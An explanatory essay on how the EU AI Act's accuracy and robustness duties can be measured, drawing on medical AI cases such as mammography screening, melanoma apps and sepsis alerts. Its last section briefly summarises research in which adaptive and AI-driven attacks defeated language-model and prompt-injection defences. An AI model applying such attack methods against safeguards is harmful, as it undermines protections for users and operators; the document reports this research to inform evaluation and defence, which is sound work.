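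A provider that met this standard would get a presumption of conformity. One that fell short could still sell its system if it proved that other benefits outweighed the lower accuracy. The proposal's great merit is that it gives providers something they can test. It is also fairly lenient on companies, and the project behind it had support or input from several of them, including Amazon and Microsoft. Schnurr considers whether AI should have to beat humans, to make up for risks such as opacity, but he doubts that anyone could offset such different risks and benefits against each other. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues are more open to a higher bar, noting that an AI system may be biased and that its decisions are difficult to contest. Scale is a further reason for a higher bar, because a model's blind spot affects patients in every hospital that uses it rather than just one doctor's patients.

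Dermatologists also vary widely in skill, which an average hides. If a system that only matched the average dermatologist replaced them all, it would help the patients of weaker dermatologists and harm those of better ones. Comparing the system with the best clinician avoids this, but that clinician is hard to identify fairly. Suppose 50 dermatologists each have a true recall of 85% and take a test with 20 melanomas. About two of them will find all 20 by luck, and a provider would then have to match a perfect score that none of the dermatologists could reliably repeat.

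It is often better to compare a system with the existing procedure than with an individual doctor, because the procedure is what patients would otherwise get. In the English skin cancer service, that may be teledermatology, in which a dermatologist assesses photographs remotely. *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care*, a page by DERM's maker, Skin Analytics, quotes NICE's finding that DERM may identify cancer with similar accuracy to teledermatology. A comparison with the existing procedure can also include waiting times, which a comparison between a model and a doctor leaves out.

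How accurate a system must be also depends on its role in the procedure. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe a hospital where dermatologists examine high-risk patients every year, while everyone else relies on a general practitioner to notice a suspicious mole. They argue that AI should do better than the dermatologists if it replaces the yearly examination, but that lower accuracy may be enough if it only supplements the general practitioner. For example, a general practitioner alone might find 14 of 20 melanomas, and an app might find 12. If the app's 12 include four that the general practitioner would have missed, the two together find 18, provided that the general practitioner acts on every alert and doesn't become less careful because of the app.

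The relevant comparison for an assistive tool is therefore between clinicians with the tool and clinicians without it. The original Epic model looks even weaker by this measure. It flagged 843 sepsis cases in Michigan, but only 183 of those patients had not received antibiotics in good time, so it could have made a difference in at most 7% of all sepsis cases. Trials with real users are slower and more expensive than tests on stored data, which may be why providers so often report only the model's results.

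The accuracy a triage system needs depends on what happens to the people it doesn't flag. If they wait longer but a doctor eventually sees them all, a moderate recall may be tolerable, as long as the queue is in a better order than before and the delay isn't dangerous, as it may well be in an emergency department. If the system sends people home, nobody will catch the cases it misses, so its recall should be at least as good as that of the doctor it replaces. DERM removes lesions from the urgent cancer pathway when it classifies them as not cancer. NICE's committee therefore agreed, in its *Committee discussion*, that sensitivity for cancer matters as much as identifying harmless lesions.

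Some systems have no usable benchmark for accuracy. A bank rarely learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid their loans, so it can't fully measure the accuracy of its credit scoring or of the loan officers it relied on before. Other systems perform tasks that nobody did before. In these cases, Schnurr suggests asking, case by case, whether the system is accurate enough to avoid causing risks to the people concerned. This nearly restates the legal requirement and gives the provider little to test against. Regulators have set numerical limits for a few specific uses, but the Act contains none.

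### Can providers choose flattering metrics?

The main objection to such an open-ended duty is that the party that wants to sell the product also chooses the metrics, the test data and the threshold. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues consider the open wording necessary because high-risk systems vary so much, but they warn that it leaves room for poor choices that may lead to harm.

A true accuracy figure can make a model look better than it is. The melanoma model clears 9,483 people, of whom 9,481 are healthy, so its maker could advertise it as 99.98% accurate at ruling out melanoma. By the same measure, the useless app that always answers "no" would score 99.8%. DERM's publicity used a figure of this type. The headline of Associated Press' *AI skin cancer detection app claims 99.8% accuracy rate* (2025) specified that the rate was for ruling out cancer. *Skin Analytics DERM gets CE mark for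 autonomous cancer detection* (Alexander, 2025) gave it simply as an accuracy rate, against 98.9% for dermatologists. If the figure is the share of cleared lesions that proved harmless, it is informative among urgent referrals, where clearing everyone would be right only 94% of the time, but it would mean very little for the general public.

A common argument is that the Act's documentation duties will expose poorly chosen metrics. Annex IV requires the provider to name its metrics, explain why they suit the system, describe the test data and report accuracy by group. Recital 74 urges providers to communicate performance without misleading statements. The provider of a melanoma app would therefore have to justify using plain accuracy as a metric for a disease that affects one person in 500, which seems difficult to do.

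This reply works only if someone competent reads the documents. For most uses in Annex III, no outsider has to read them before the system goes on sale. Medical devices get more scrutiny, but even an expert might have passed the original Epic model, because its performance was measured by AUROC, a respectable metric. Its weaknesses were the definition of sepsis and the timing of the alerts. Annex IV asks for labelling procedures "where relevant", so an attentive assessor might have noticed them.

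Providers can also lack the information themselves. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) examined hiring systems built on another company's general-purpose language model. The provider of the hiring system is responsible for compliance but may be unable to get the technical details it needs from the model's developer. It can test the system on its own set of CVs, but without knowing what data the developer used for training, it may be unable to rule out that the training data included some of the test material.

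Common reporting rules would make it harder for providers to choose figures that flatter their systems. Schnurr recommends standards for individual fields, with agreed metrics and test sets, whereas the planned European standard on accuracy is "not specific to any particular sector", according to its abstract on StandICT.eu. A simple general rule could still help if it required every provider to publish the numbers of true and false positives and negatives at its recommended cut-off, for each main group of users. Anyone could then calculate recall, specificity and precision, as well as net benefit based on their own view of how much each type of error matters. They would also need to know exactly what the provider had counted as a positive case, and when.

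## Robust to what, and how is robustness measured?

An accuracy figure describes how a system performed on one set of data under one set of conditions. A hospital may later buy a new scanner, treat different patients or receive a tampered image. No system withstands every possible change, so "robust" means little until the provider specifies what must stay stable and under which changes. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, call these "robustness of what" and "robustness to what".

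### What must stay stable, and against which changes

A system's performance must stay stable on the metrics that matter for its purpose. A provider of software that reads mammograms (breast X-rays) might require recall to stay above 85% but tolerate some extra false alarms. Tamponi and colleagues describe a filter that selects videos for children. Nearly every video it selects has to be safe, even if it also rejects many harmless ones.

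The use case, the data and the model help a provider work out which changes matter. A self-driving car may face deliberate attacks, while an epidemiologist's forecast of how a virus will spread probably won't. A system that reads CT scans must work with different scanners, patient sizes and radiation doses. Images suffer from noise and blur, while text contains typos and unfamiliar wording. Models also differ in their weaknesses. Batch normalisation, a common training technique, tends to improve accuracy but makes some models easier to attack.

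The hospital triage model will be used during flu seasons and with new monitors, and its data may contain mistyped temperatures and missing pulse readings. The model's design also adds risks. If it is a decision tree with a cutoff at 38.0 degrees, a thermometer that reads 0.2 degrees too high could change many patients' rankings at once.

Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of similar models that detect disease in medical images. One study tested a kidney cancer model against six kinds of attack, each at three strengths. The other trained a tuberculosis model on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American X-rays. Both reported AUROC with and without the change in images, but a model's result on one test doesn't show how it would do on the other. The comparison shows how much tests differ in practice, though it is weaker evidence that they ought to differ. Tissue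 slides also vary between laboratories, so a hospital would want to know how the kidney model handles that variation.

### A small drop can hide a worse model

Researchers often measure robustness, as Nolte and colleagues explain, by comparing a model's accuracy on ordinary test data with its accuracy on changed data. A smaller drop counts as better robustness. This can be misleading. Suppose model A falls from 95% to 80% when a hospital changes its scanner, while model B falls from 82% to 79%. B loses 3 points and A loses 15, but A is more accurate with both scanners. In the extreme case, the melanoma app that always answers "no" has a drop of zero, because its recall is 0% before and after any change.

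*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) uses a more refined measure called effective robustness, which compares a model's accuracy on changed data with the accuracy typical of models that score the same on ordinary data. Suppose model A scores 95% on ordinary data and 80% on changed data, while model B scores 82% and 79%. If models that score 95% usually fall to 82%, A is 2 points below expectation. If models that score 82% usually fall to 70%, B is 9 points above it. Effective robustness helps researchers find training methods that improve robustness, but a hospital choosing between the two models should still prefer A under the tested conditions, because A is more accurate on both kinds of data.

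A's larger drop still matters, because A's accuracy might fall below B's if the new scanner's images get worse as it ages. Providers should therefore report accuracy in both conditions, and preferably at several strengths of change, rather than only the difference between them.

### Testing at new hospitals and on new machines

The most direct test of robustness to natural change, which medical researchers call external validation, uses data from somewhere the developer has never collected any. *A Review of Machine Learning Approaches to Eye Disease Detection* distinguishes four forms, which use data from a later period, another place, another device or another population. A model that passes one can still fail the others. For example, an eye-scan model that works at ten new hospitals may fail on images from a camera that none of them uses.

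The mammography device can make a large difference to how well AI performs in breast screening. In a Swiss study, *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial product, iCAD's ProFound AI, on 22,673 mammograms from six screening sites. The software scores each mammogram from 0 to 100. The researchers found that a single cut-off of 23 best balanced recall and specificity over all the images, then checked the results for each type of machine.

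| Machine | Cancers flagged | Recall | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 67 of 74 | 90.5% | 76.9% | 83.7% |
| GE | 19 of 21 | 90.5% | 77.6% | 84.0% |
| Philips | 23 of 35 | 65.7% | 95.4% | 80.5% |

Scores on the Philips machine were generally much lower, so the shared cut-off missed a third of the cancers. Balanced accuracy barely reflects this problem, because higher specificity made up for most of the lost recall. A provider that measured robustness by the stability of balanced accuracy would have seen a difference of about 3 points, compared with 25 points for recall.

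Using a separate cut-off for each machine helped. With a cut-off of 16, recall on the Philips machine rose to 77%, but that was still well below the other two. The most likely explanation is the training data, because an iCAD executive told the researchers that most of the images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. Differences in image processing or quality could also be responsible. The estimate is also imprecise because it is based on only 35 cancers, and the 95% confidence interval for the first Philips figure runs from 48% to 81%. The researchers also chose the cut-offs on the same images they used to test them, which tends to make the results look better than they would on new images.

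Other studies of medical imaging have found similar losses. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* reports that AUC (the same measure as AUROC) fell by an average of 0.12 on external data. In *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, models lost up to 24% of their specificity at new sites, although recall stayed above 85% in most tests. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found that only 18.8% of the studies it covered used external validation, and none tested robustness to noise.

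External validation requires collecting new data, getting permission to use it and waiting to find out which patients were really ill. It also can't cover machines that haven't been built yet.

### Simulated corruption

A cheaper method is to damage existing test data on purpose. Developers can add noise to an image, blur it or reduce its contrast, then measure accuracy at each level of damage. For the triage model, they could delete every tenth pulse reading or add half a degree to every temperature. They already know the right answers, so they can run thousands of these tests in a day. They can also repeat the tests exactly on the next version of the model.

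Tests that use simulated changes are limited because real changes may not resemble them. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* found that robustness to simulated changes was largely uncorrelated with robustness to natural ones, except in some models trained to resist attacks. However, *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) found that some selections of simulated corruptions predict natural robustness much better than others, and it proposes a method for choosing them.

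Simulated corruption is therefore good evidence about faults that developers can imitate closely, such as a missing value or a badly calibrated thermometer, but weaker evidence about a new hospital, where many things change at once. Adding random noise to the Siemens mammograms in the Swiss study might well have revealed nothing about the Philips machine.

### Searching for the worst case

Noise is random, but an attacker chooses the change that does the most damage. Tests for adversarial examples therefore look for the worst case within a stated limit. Let x be an input, y its correct label, f the model and L the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. If the attacker may change each part of the input by at most r, the worst-case loss is

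L_worst(x, y) = the maximum of L(f(x′), y) over all x′ whose parts each differ from those of x by at most r

For images, the parts are colour values, which computers usually store as whole numbers from 0 to 255. A limit of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every colour value by up to 8 steps, about 3% of the full range. People often don't notice such a change.

There are too many possible altered images to test them all, so testers search for ones that the model gets wrong. A standard method, projected gradient descent, calculates whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the loss. It changes each value slightly in that direction, brings any value that has gone too far back within the limit, and repeats. Finding an altered image that the model gets wrong proves that the model is vulnerable. If the search finds none, a better search might still succeed, so accuracy under attack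 can overestimate worst-case accuracy.

The estimate can be very optimistic. Some defences disrupt the gradients that guide the search without removing the adversarial examples, a problem known as gradient masking. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes how the developers of AutoAttack, now a standard set of four attacks, rechecked more than 50 defended models with it. They measured lower robustness than before in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points. One of the four attacks doesn't use gradients, so gradient masking alone can't block it.

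Even a slightly less thorough search for successful attacks raises the robustness score. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out one of AutoAttack's four attacks and cut the number of steps from 100 to 40, among other reductions. The resulting accuracy was about 0.5% higher than on the public leaderboard. This didn't affect the paper's own comparisons, because it tested every model the same way, but a provider could use the same shortcut to get just above a threshold.

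Testing at a single limit is also risky because a failed attack can look like robustness, as *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) points out. Testers can check for this by raising the limit r until the attacker may replace the whole image. No model can then recognise what the original image showed, so if accuracy stays high, the attack isn't working.

*RobustBench*, a public leaderboard for image models, uses AutoAttack and invites attacks designed for a particular defence. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, gives the results of the most robust model in each of its main categories. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

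| Test images | Limit on the attacker | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per colour value | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 in total (Euclidean distance) | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per colour value | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per colour value | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so unlisted models may do better. The listed models still score much higher than models without special training. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that AutoAttack reduced nearly all such models it tested to below 10% accuracy.

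None of these scores measures how a model would handle other kinds of attack, such as rotating the image or sticking a patch on it. Talluri describes a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could pick the most damaging option, the models did worse than random guessing. Many high-risk systems also have no obvious equivalent to a limit on how much each colour value can change. A loan applicant who wants to mislead a credit model will invent a salary or hide a debt, and the relevant constraint is which of those lies the bank can check.

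### What a certificate guarantees

Formal certification tries to prove that no input altered within the limit causes an error, whereas an attack searches for one that does. An exact answer can take too long to compute for a large network, so many methods calculate a cautious bound.

Interval bound propagation, one of the simplest methods, replaces each input with a range and works out the range of possible values after every layer of the network. Suppose an input lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the network copies it to two neurons and subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but the method treats the two neurons as if they could vary separately, so it returns a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Such overestimates build up over many layers, and the method may fail to certify a model that is robust.

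A certificate therefore gives a pessimistic estimate and an attack an optimistic one, with the truth somewhere between them:

certified accuracy ≤ true worst-case accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

The gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy can be small or very large. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports both figures for two networks on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 2/255. The first network, which was trained so that a program could certify it, scored 68.4% under AutoAttack and 65.1% certified, so its worst-case accuracy lies between those figures. The second was trained only on adversarial examples. It scored higher under attack, at 72.4%, and may be the more robust of the two, but the program couldn't prove this. Its certified accuracy was close to zero because the program couldn't verify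 any of the first ten images within the time limit of 1,000 seconds.

The certifiable network was right on 79.2% of ordinary images, compared with 88.7% for the other. At the larger limit of 8/255, the corresponding certifiable network was right on 53.7% of ordinary images, and its certified accuracy was 35.8%. These were small networks, and few providers would accept such figures in a product.

The guarantee also covers only one kind of change, up to one size, around the particular images the program checked. A certificate for 2/255 doesn't apply to a rotated image or one from a new scanner, and a new patient's image needs its own check. The software that issues certificates can be wrong too. Talluri mentions a test suite that revealed bugs in three established programs.

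Certification is more promising for small models with few inputs. If the triage model were a single decision tree, the provider could check every branch to see whether an error of 0.2 degrees could ever move a patient from priority one to priority three. A hospital would probably find that more useful than a certificate about colour values.

### Does resistance to attack have to cost accuracy?

The usual way to make a model resist adversarial examples is adversarial training. Developers attack the model during training and teach it the right answers for the altered inputs. This generally lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, and researchers disagree about whether this loss is avoidable.

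A simplified example illustrates the argument that robustness unavoidably reduces accuracy. Suppose a melanoma model can rely on the shape of a mole's border, which gives the right answer 90% of the time, or on a faint pattern in the colour values, which gives it 97% of the time. An attacker can erase or fake the pattern with tiny changes but can't alter the border. A model that uses the pattern is 97% accurate on ordinary images but fails under attack. One that uses the border is 90% accurate in both cases, so robustness lowers its accuracy on ordinary images by 7 points. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) summarises earlier research that attributes this conflict to features that are useful for prediction but easy to disturb. Losing these features may also weaken the privacy of training data, since they protect it according to *Reducing information dependency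 does not cause training data privacy* (2026).

More data might not remove the conflict between robustness and ordinary accuracy. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, in one simplified setting, adversarial training leaves a fixed loss of ordinary accuracy even with unlimited data, except in a special case. This loss can therefore be inherent, though real images are far more complicated than that setting.

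Other researchers, whom Nolte and colleagues cite, believe that a model can be both accurate and robust. One argument for this is geometric. If images from different classes always differ by more than 2r, an attacker who can change an image by at most r can never make it look more like the wrong class than the right one. Such a model must then exist, and any loss of accuracy comes from how developers train models. Better methods seem to help. Additional unlabelled data has reduced the loss, and *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports gains on both measures. But gains over earlier robust models don't show that a robust model can be as accurate as the best ordinary ones.

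Bunzel made that comparison for 186 robust models. When the same architecture had a published result without adversarial training, the robust versions were on average 4 to 14 points less accurate on ordinary images, depending on the category. Only two robust models beat their matched baseline, each by about 0.4 points. Bunzel did not retrain the models under identical conditions, so the exact gaps are uncertain. Image models still normally lose a sizeable amount of accuracy when they are made robust.

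Whether robustness must reduce accuracy probably depends on the task. A photograph of a cat differs from one of a lorry in many obvious ways, so the geometric argument may well apply. An early tumour may differ from healthy tissue only in a few faint details, so accuracy and robustness could conflict there. Providers can't wait for researchers to settle this, because Article 9 of the Act calls for an "appropriate balance" between measures. The right balance for a mammography system that only hospital staff can access may differ from that for a public app.

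### From the model to the whole system

All these tests measure models, but Article 15 applies to systems, which can get worse even when the model's score stays the same. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), a study involving Google researchers, tested Google's mammography model in the English screening programme. The researchers set the cut-off using 2016 data, then ran the model at 12 London sites in 2023 without letting it affect patient care.

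The model ranked mammograms as well as before, with an AUC of 0.98 in both periods. But at the old cut-off, it would have recalled 11.3% of women for further tests at one screening service and 12.3% at the other. The first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks, the researchers changed the cut-off, and the model's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. Someone who looked only at the AUC would have concluded that nothing had changed, even though the clinics would have had far more women to test than they expected.

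Human review can also make a system more robust than its model. Suppose a change of machine cuts a model's recall from 90% to 66%, and a radiologist who reads every mammogram separately finds 85% of cancers. If their mistakes are independent and either can call a patient back for more tests, the share of cancers that both miss rises from 1.5% to 5.1%. The system's recall therefore falls by less than 4 points, compared with 24 for the model alone. In practice the protection is weaker, because some tumours are hard for both the model and the radiologist to detect. Blum and colleagues also warn that radiologists may dismiss a suspicious finding when the software gives it a low score. If the radiologist reads only the mammograms that the model flags, they can't catch any of the cancers that the model misses.

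The rules for combining human and machine decisions can matter more than the choice of model. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* compares screening programmes before and after they introduced AI, or with and without it. Recall rates fell by 20% in a Danish programme and rose by 13% in a Spanish one. The review attributes such differences to the cut-off and to how programmes resolve disagreements, rather than to the algorithm.

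Model scores also leave out cases that the model never processes. The Swiss study excluded about 17% of its original sample because one site's machine was incompatible with the software for most of the period and technical problems ruled out several hundred other mammograms. The researchers had good reason to exclude these cases, but a hospital would still need to have them read. Kelly and colleagues note that a human second reader has to remain available for such cases, so the system's robustness depends partly on staffing.

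Assessors therefore need to test more than the model. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) translates the robustness requirements into seven checks, including tests under extreme loads, monitoring for changes in the data, backup components and a way to hand control to a human. Only one, which checks whether the model's stated confidence matches its performance, is aimed at the model alone. Another is to cause faults deliberately in conditions close to real use. For the triage system, an assessor could warn staff, disconnect the server on a busy afternoon and measure how long the nurses take to switch to the paper protocol.

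### Feedback loops and consistent performance

The feedback loops that Article 15 mentions can distort the measurement of robustness as well as the system itself. For most women, a screening programme finds out whether they have cancer only if it calls them back for further tests or if symptoms appear later. Kelly and colleagues found that the model's recall was 91.3% when they counted only cancers found at the screening itself, but 54.1% when they included cancers that came to light over the following 39 months.

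If a programme lets the model decide whom to recall and then checks its performance against the cancers found at screening, the model will appear to have caught nearly all of them, because nobody examined the women it cleared. The share of cancers it catches could fall for years before the figures showed it. Retraining on these records would reinforce the mistakes, as in the triage example. Human readers can reduce this risk by checking a random sample of the cleared mammograms. Linking the records to a cancer registry, as Blum and colleagues did, also reveals missed cases, but only after a delay.

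Feedback loops can also arise through people's behaviour. If job applicants learn that a hiring model favours certain phrases, more of them will use those phrases, which then no longer help to identify good candidates. This makes the Act's distinction between robustness and cybersecurity harder to apply, since it is unclear when sensible preparation becomes manipulation.

Such slow changes are one reason the Act requires systems to perform "consistently" throughout their lifecycle. Nolte and colleagues discuss reading this as low variance over time, which is difficult to apply when the events that matter are rare. The London deployment found 73 cancers among 9,266 women in six to seven weeks, roughly ten a week. A stable model that catches 90% of cancers would still, by chance, catch seven or fewer out of ten in about one week in 14. A provider would waste a lot of effort investigating every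 such week, but could miss a real decline by ignoring them. Recall rates are easier to monitor because every woman screened counts towards them, which helps explain why the researchers could spot the problem with the cut-off so soon.

Variance also fails to distinguish harmless fluctuation from steady decline. A model whose accuracy falls from 92% to 88% over two years could have the same variance as one that moves back and forth between those figures. A more useful definition of consistency would combine a minimum accuracy with a test for trends, and state how many cases the provider needs to draw a conclusion. The minimum depends on how much harm is acceptable, so it can't come from the test results.

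Unchanged software can still perform differently from one machine to another. In the Swiss study, a single cut-off missed far more cancers on one machine than on the others. Separate cut-offs made detection more even, but radiologists would then have to remember that a score of 20 is a warning on a Philips machine and unremarkable on a Siemens one. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* notes that developers also update mammography software regularly. An update can improve average accuracy but make a hospital's existing cut-off unsuitable, so the hospital needs to repeat its local tests before installing the new version.

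## Why is it hard to set a reasonable threshold for robustness?

A triage model might rank 92% of patients correctly in tests with one brand of monitor and 87% with another. Those results don't establish whether 87% is good enough, so someone has to set an acceptance threshold. This is hard for four main reasons. The law describes the required level in several ways that aren't obviously consistent. Ruling out rare failures takes a very large number of tests. Attackers look for the inputs on which a system fails. A published threshold also gives companies a reason to prepare for the test instead of making the system safer.

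### "Appropriate", "as resilient as possible" and "acceptable"

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of robustness but also requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" against faults, while Article 9 allows some remaining risk. These provisions can lead to different results. Suppose a hospital's triage software is down for 20 hours a year. One backup server would cut this to an hour, a second to three minutes and a third to nine seconds. "As resilient as possible" seems to require the third server, and then a fourth, while one or two might be "appropriate".

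Nolte and colleagues reconcile the two paragraphs by treating "appropriate" as the general principle and "as resilient as possible" as its meaning for robustness. On their reading, the provider must aim for the highest level of robustness, but within limits set by the system's purpose, the state of the art and the need to balance robustness against other requirements. They find that the provider owes slightly less protection against attacks than against faults such as a broken thermometer, because the fifth paragraph, which covers cybersecurity, says only that systems must be "resilient".

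Their reading leaves open whether a provider may stop because the next measure costs too much. Teichmann argues in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* that it may. He reads the Act using a principle from safety engineering, "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), under which a company keeps reducing risk until the cost of the next measure would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Such a company would probably buy the first server and perhaps the second, but not a third that saves less than three minutes a year. This reading is generous to providers, because Article 9 requires them to reduce risks "as far as technically feasible", and a third server is technically feasible.

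The EU has already argued over how far manufacturers must reduce risk, in its rules for medical devices. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) describes how device law required manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible". The international standard on risk management interpreted this as "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which let manufacturers consider costs. The European Commission objected in 2010, and the standard's European edition then ruled out economic considerations. The organisations that certify devices reported uncertainty about "where to stop reducing risk", and some consultants advised companies to put their economic analysis in a separate document. The advice doesn't show how many companies did this, but it suggests that a strict rule can lead companies to hide decisions about cost rather than stop making them.

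Fraser and Bello y Villarino prefer a test of reasonableness, as in the law of negligence. The test depends on the likelihood and severity of harm, the cost of a precaution and the precaution's effect on the usefulness of the activity. A speed limit of 5 km/h would prevent many accidents but would make driving almost pointless. A triage model could give top priority to every patient with a missing pulse reading, but this would delay everyone else. Reasonableness can also be stricter than technical feasibility. If a system is still too dangerous after the provider has taken every feasible precaution, the provider shouldn't sell it.

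The main objection is that engineers would have to make value judgements on behalf of the public while their employer profits from a lenient answer. Fraser and Bello y Villarino take this seriously, and want regulators and affected people to have a say in what counts as acceptable. They were commenting on drafts of the Act, and the final text doesn't clearly favour either side. Legislators adopted "technically feasible" from the Parliament's draft but dropped its requirement that risks be "reasonably" judged acceptable. They kept the Council's proposal to limit Article 9 to risks that a provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design or information.

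A court could decide whether cost is a factor in setting the threshold, but its ruling probably wouldn't include a number. CEN and CENELEC's draft risk management standard requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

### How many tests a rare failure needs

Suppose a system fails on each test with probability p, and the tests are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of p with 95% confidence, the provider needs enough tests to bring this chance down to 5%:

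(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

After n tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n. The next table shows how quickly the work grows if a doctor needs five minutes per case to decide whether the triage model made a serious mistake.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests without a failure | Doctor's time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | 25 hours |
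| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 250 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 2,500 hours |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | 250,000 hours |

The last row amounts to roughly 150 years of full-time work. Even one failure increases the number of tests needed. *CORE-RL* (2026), which evaluates AI control policies in simulation, calculates that about 45 runs without a failure establish a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence. By the same method, a provider that saw one failure would need 77 runs to establish the same limit.

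A system also has to be much better than the threshold to pass reliably. If the triage model's true failure rate is 1 in 2,000, half the threshold of 1 in 1,000, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 tests without a failure. The provider can improve its chances by running more tests and allowing a few failures, but this costs more.

The formula assumes independent tests, which are harder to get than they seem. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) checked an automated evaluation method on 20 components and found no false detections, so the exact upper bound on the false detection rate was 13.9%. This was within the 20% tolerance the paper had set in advance. Counting components separately under different conditions gave 0 out of 54 and an upper bound of 5.4%, but the paper treated that figure as merely descriptive. This caution makes sense, since repeated checks on one component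 may all succeed or fail together. For the same reason, 3,000 visits by 600 patients give a hospital less information than 3,000 visits by different people.

A reported rate of zero is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests were run and what counted as a test. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compared safety results from several AI developers. One OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task, while Anthropic counted tasks and allowed 30 attempts at each. The paper also notes that "0%" may be rounded. It looked for results at or near zero, so it doesn't show how common such reporting is.

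Some failures are too rare for any realistic amount of testing to rule out. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that for any limit on the number of independent tests, there is a rate of harm below which a clean result is not informative evidence of safety. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of self-driving cars, notes that operational testing alone can't establish extremely high reliability. Bayesian methods can combine test results with other evidence, such as an analysis of the design. But to establish extreme reliability, that other evidence would already have to be very strong.

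Another option, described in a draft standard on the robustness of neural networks from the international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2025), is to concentrate on difficult cases. Developers can use simulations that deliberately produce rare events, then estimate how often the system would fail. This takes fewer tests, but the estimate is only as accurate as the simulation's assumptions about how often those events happen.

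Sample size is a manageable problem for many high-risk systems. A company with several hundred thousand patient records can test for failure rates of 1 in 1,000, and many errors in medical AI are far more common than that. Sample size is a much greater problem for failures that are both rare and catastrophic, as in a system that controls part of an electricity grid.

### Attackers don't choose inputs at random

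A failure rate describes how a system performs on inputs from a particular source. Suppose a certain phrase in a referral letter moves any patient to the front of the triage queue, and the phrase appears by chance in one letter in a million. A test on 3,000 ordinary letters would almost certainly miss it. But a clinic that discovers the phrase can put it in every letter it sends, and the system will fail on all of them.

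Researchers therefore evaluate defences with adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to the defence. Many defences that looked strong against fixed attacks have failed this test. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) defeated 12 published defences for language models, and another study defeated all eight that it tested, according to a summary in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026). *The Attacker Moves Second* also found that humans were often more successful than automated attacks, so a good result against automated attacks alone may be misleading.

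Adaptive attacks also weaken defences that protect training data. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) studied attackers who use a language model's vocabulary to infer what was in its training data. One defence removed revealing entries from the vocabulary, which reduced the original attack's AUC to 0.548, only slightly better than guessing. When the attacker adapted to the defence, the AUC rose to between 0.653 and 0.694. A regulator that accepted the first figure would have overestimated the protection.

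Some defences do hold up. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) used a second AI model as an adaptive attacker, and its coordinated attacks succeeded in none of 30 scenarios. Even if the scenarios were independent, the 95% upper bound on the success rate would be 9.5%, and only for that attacker with its limited budget. The paper has stronger evidence that no attacker could authorise an action, because the researchers also checked every possible case. A limit built into a system's design can provide more assurance than a count of failed attacks, though it covers only what the design rules out.

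The number of attempts matters as well. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and about a 95% chance in 300. A success rate per attempt therefore means little unless the provider also limits how often someone can try.

AI seems to be making strong attacks easier to find. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents developed attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, and the paper proposes that any new defence should at least withstand this kind of automated research. The attacks require access to a model's internals, which the provider of a triage system can withhold, but they also transferred to other models. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that agents can probe thousands of targets at almost no extra cost, including niche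 systems that weren't previously worth attacking. That would affect many high-risk systems, but the paper doesn't measure these costs.

The ISO/IEC draft only partly addresses this problem. It suggests standard searches for adversarial examples within a fixed limit, but it doesn't require testers to design an attack against the particular defence.

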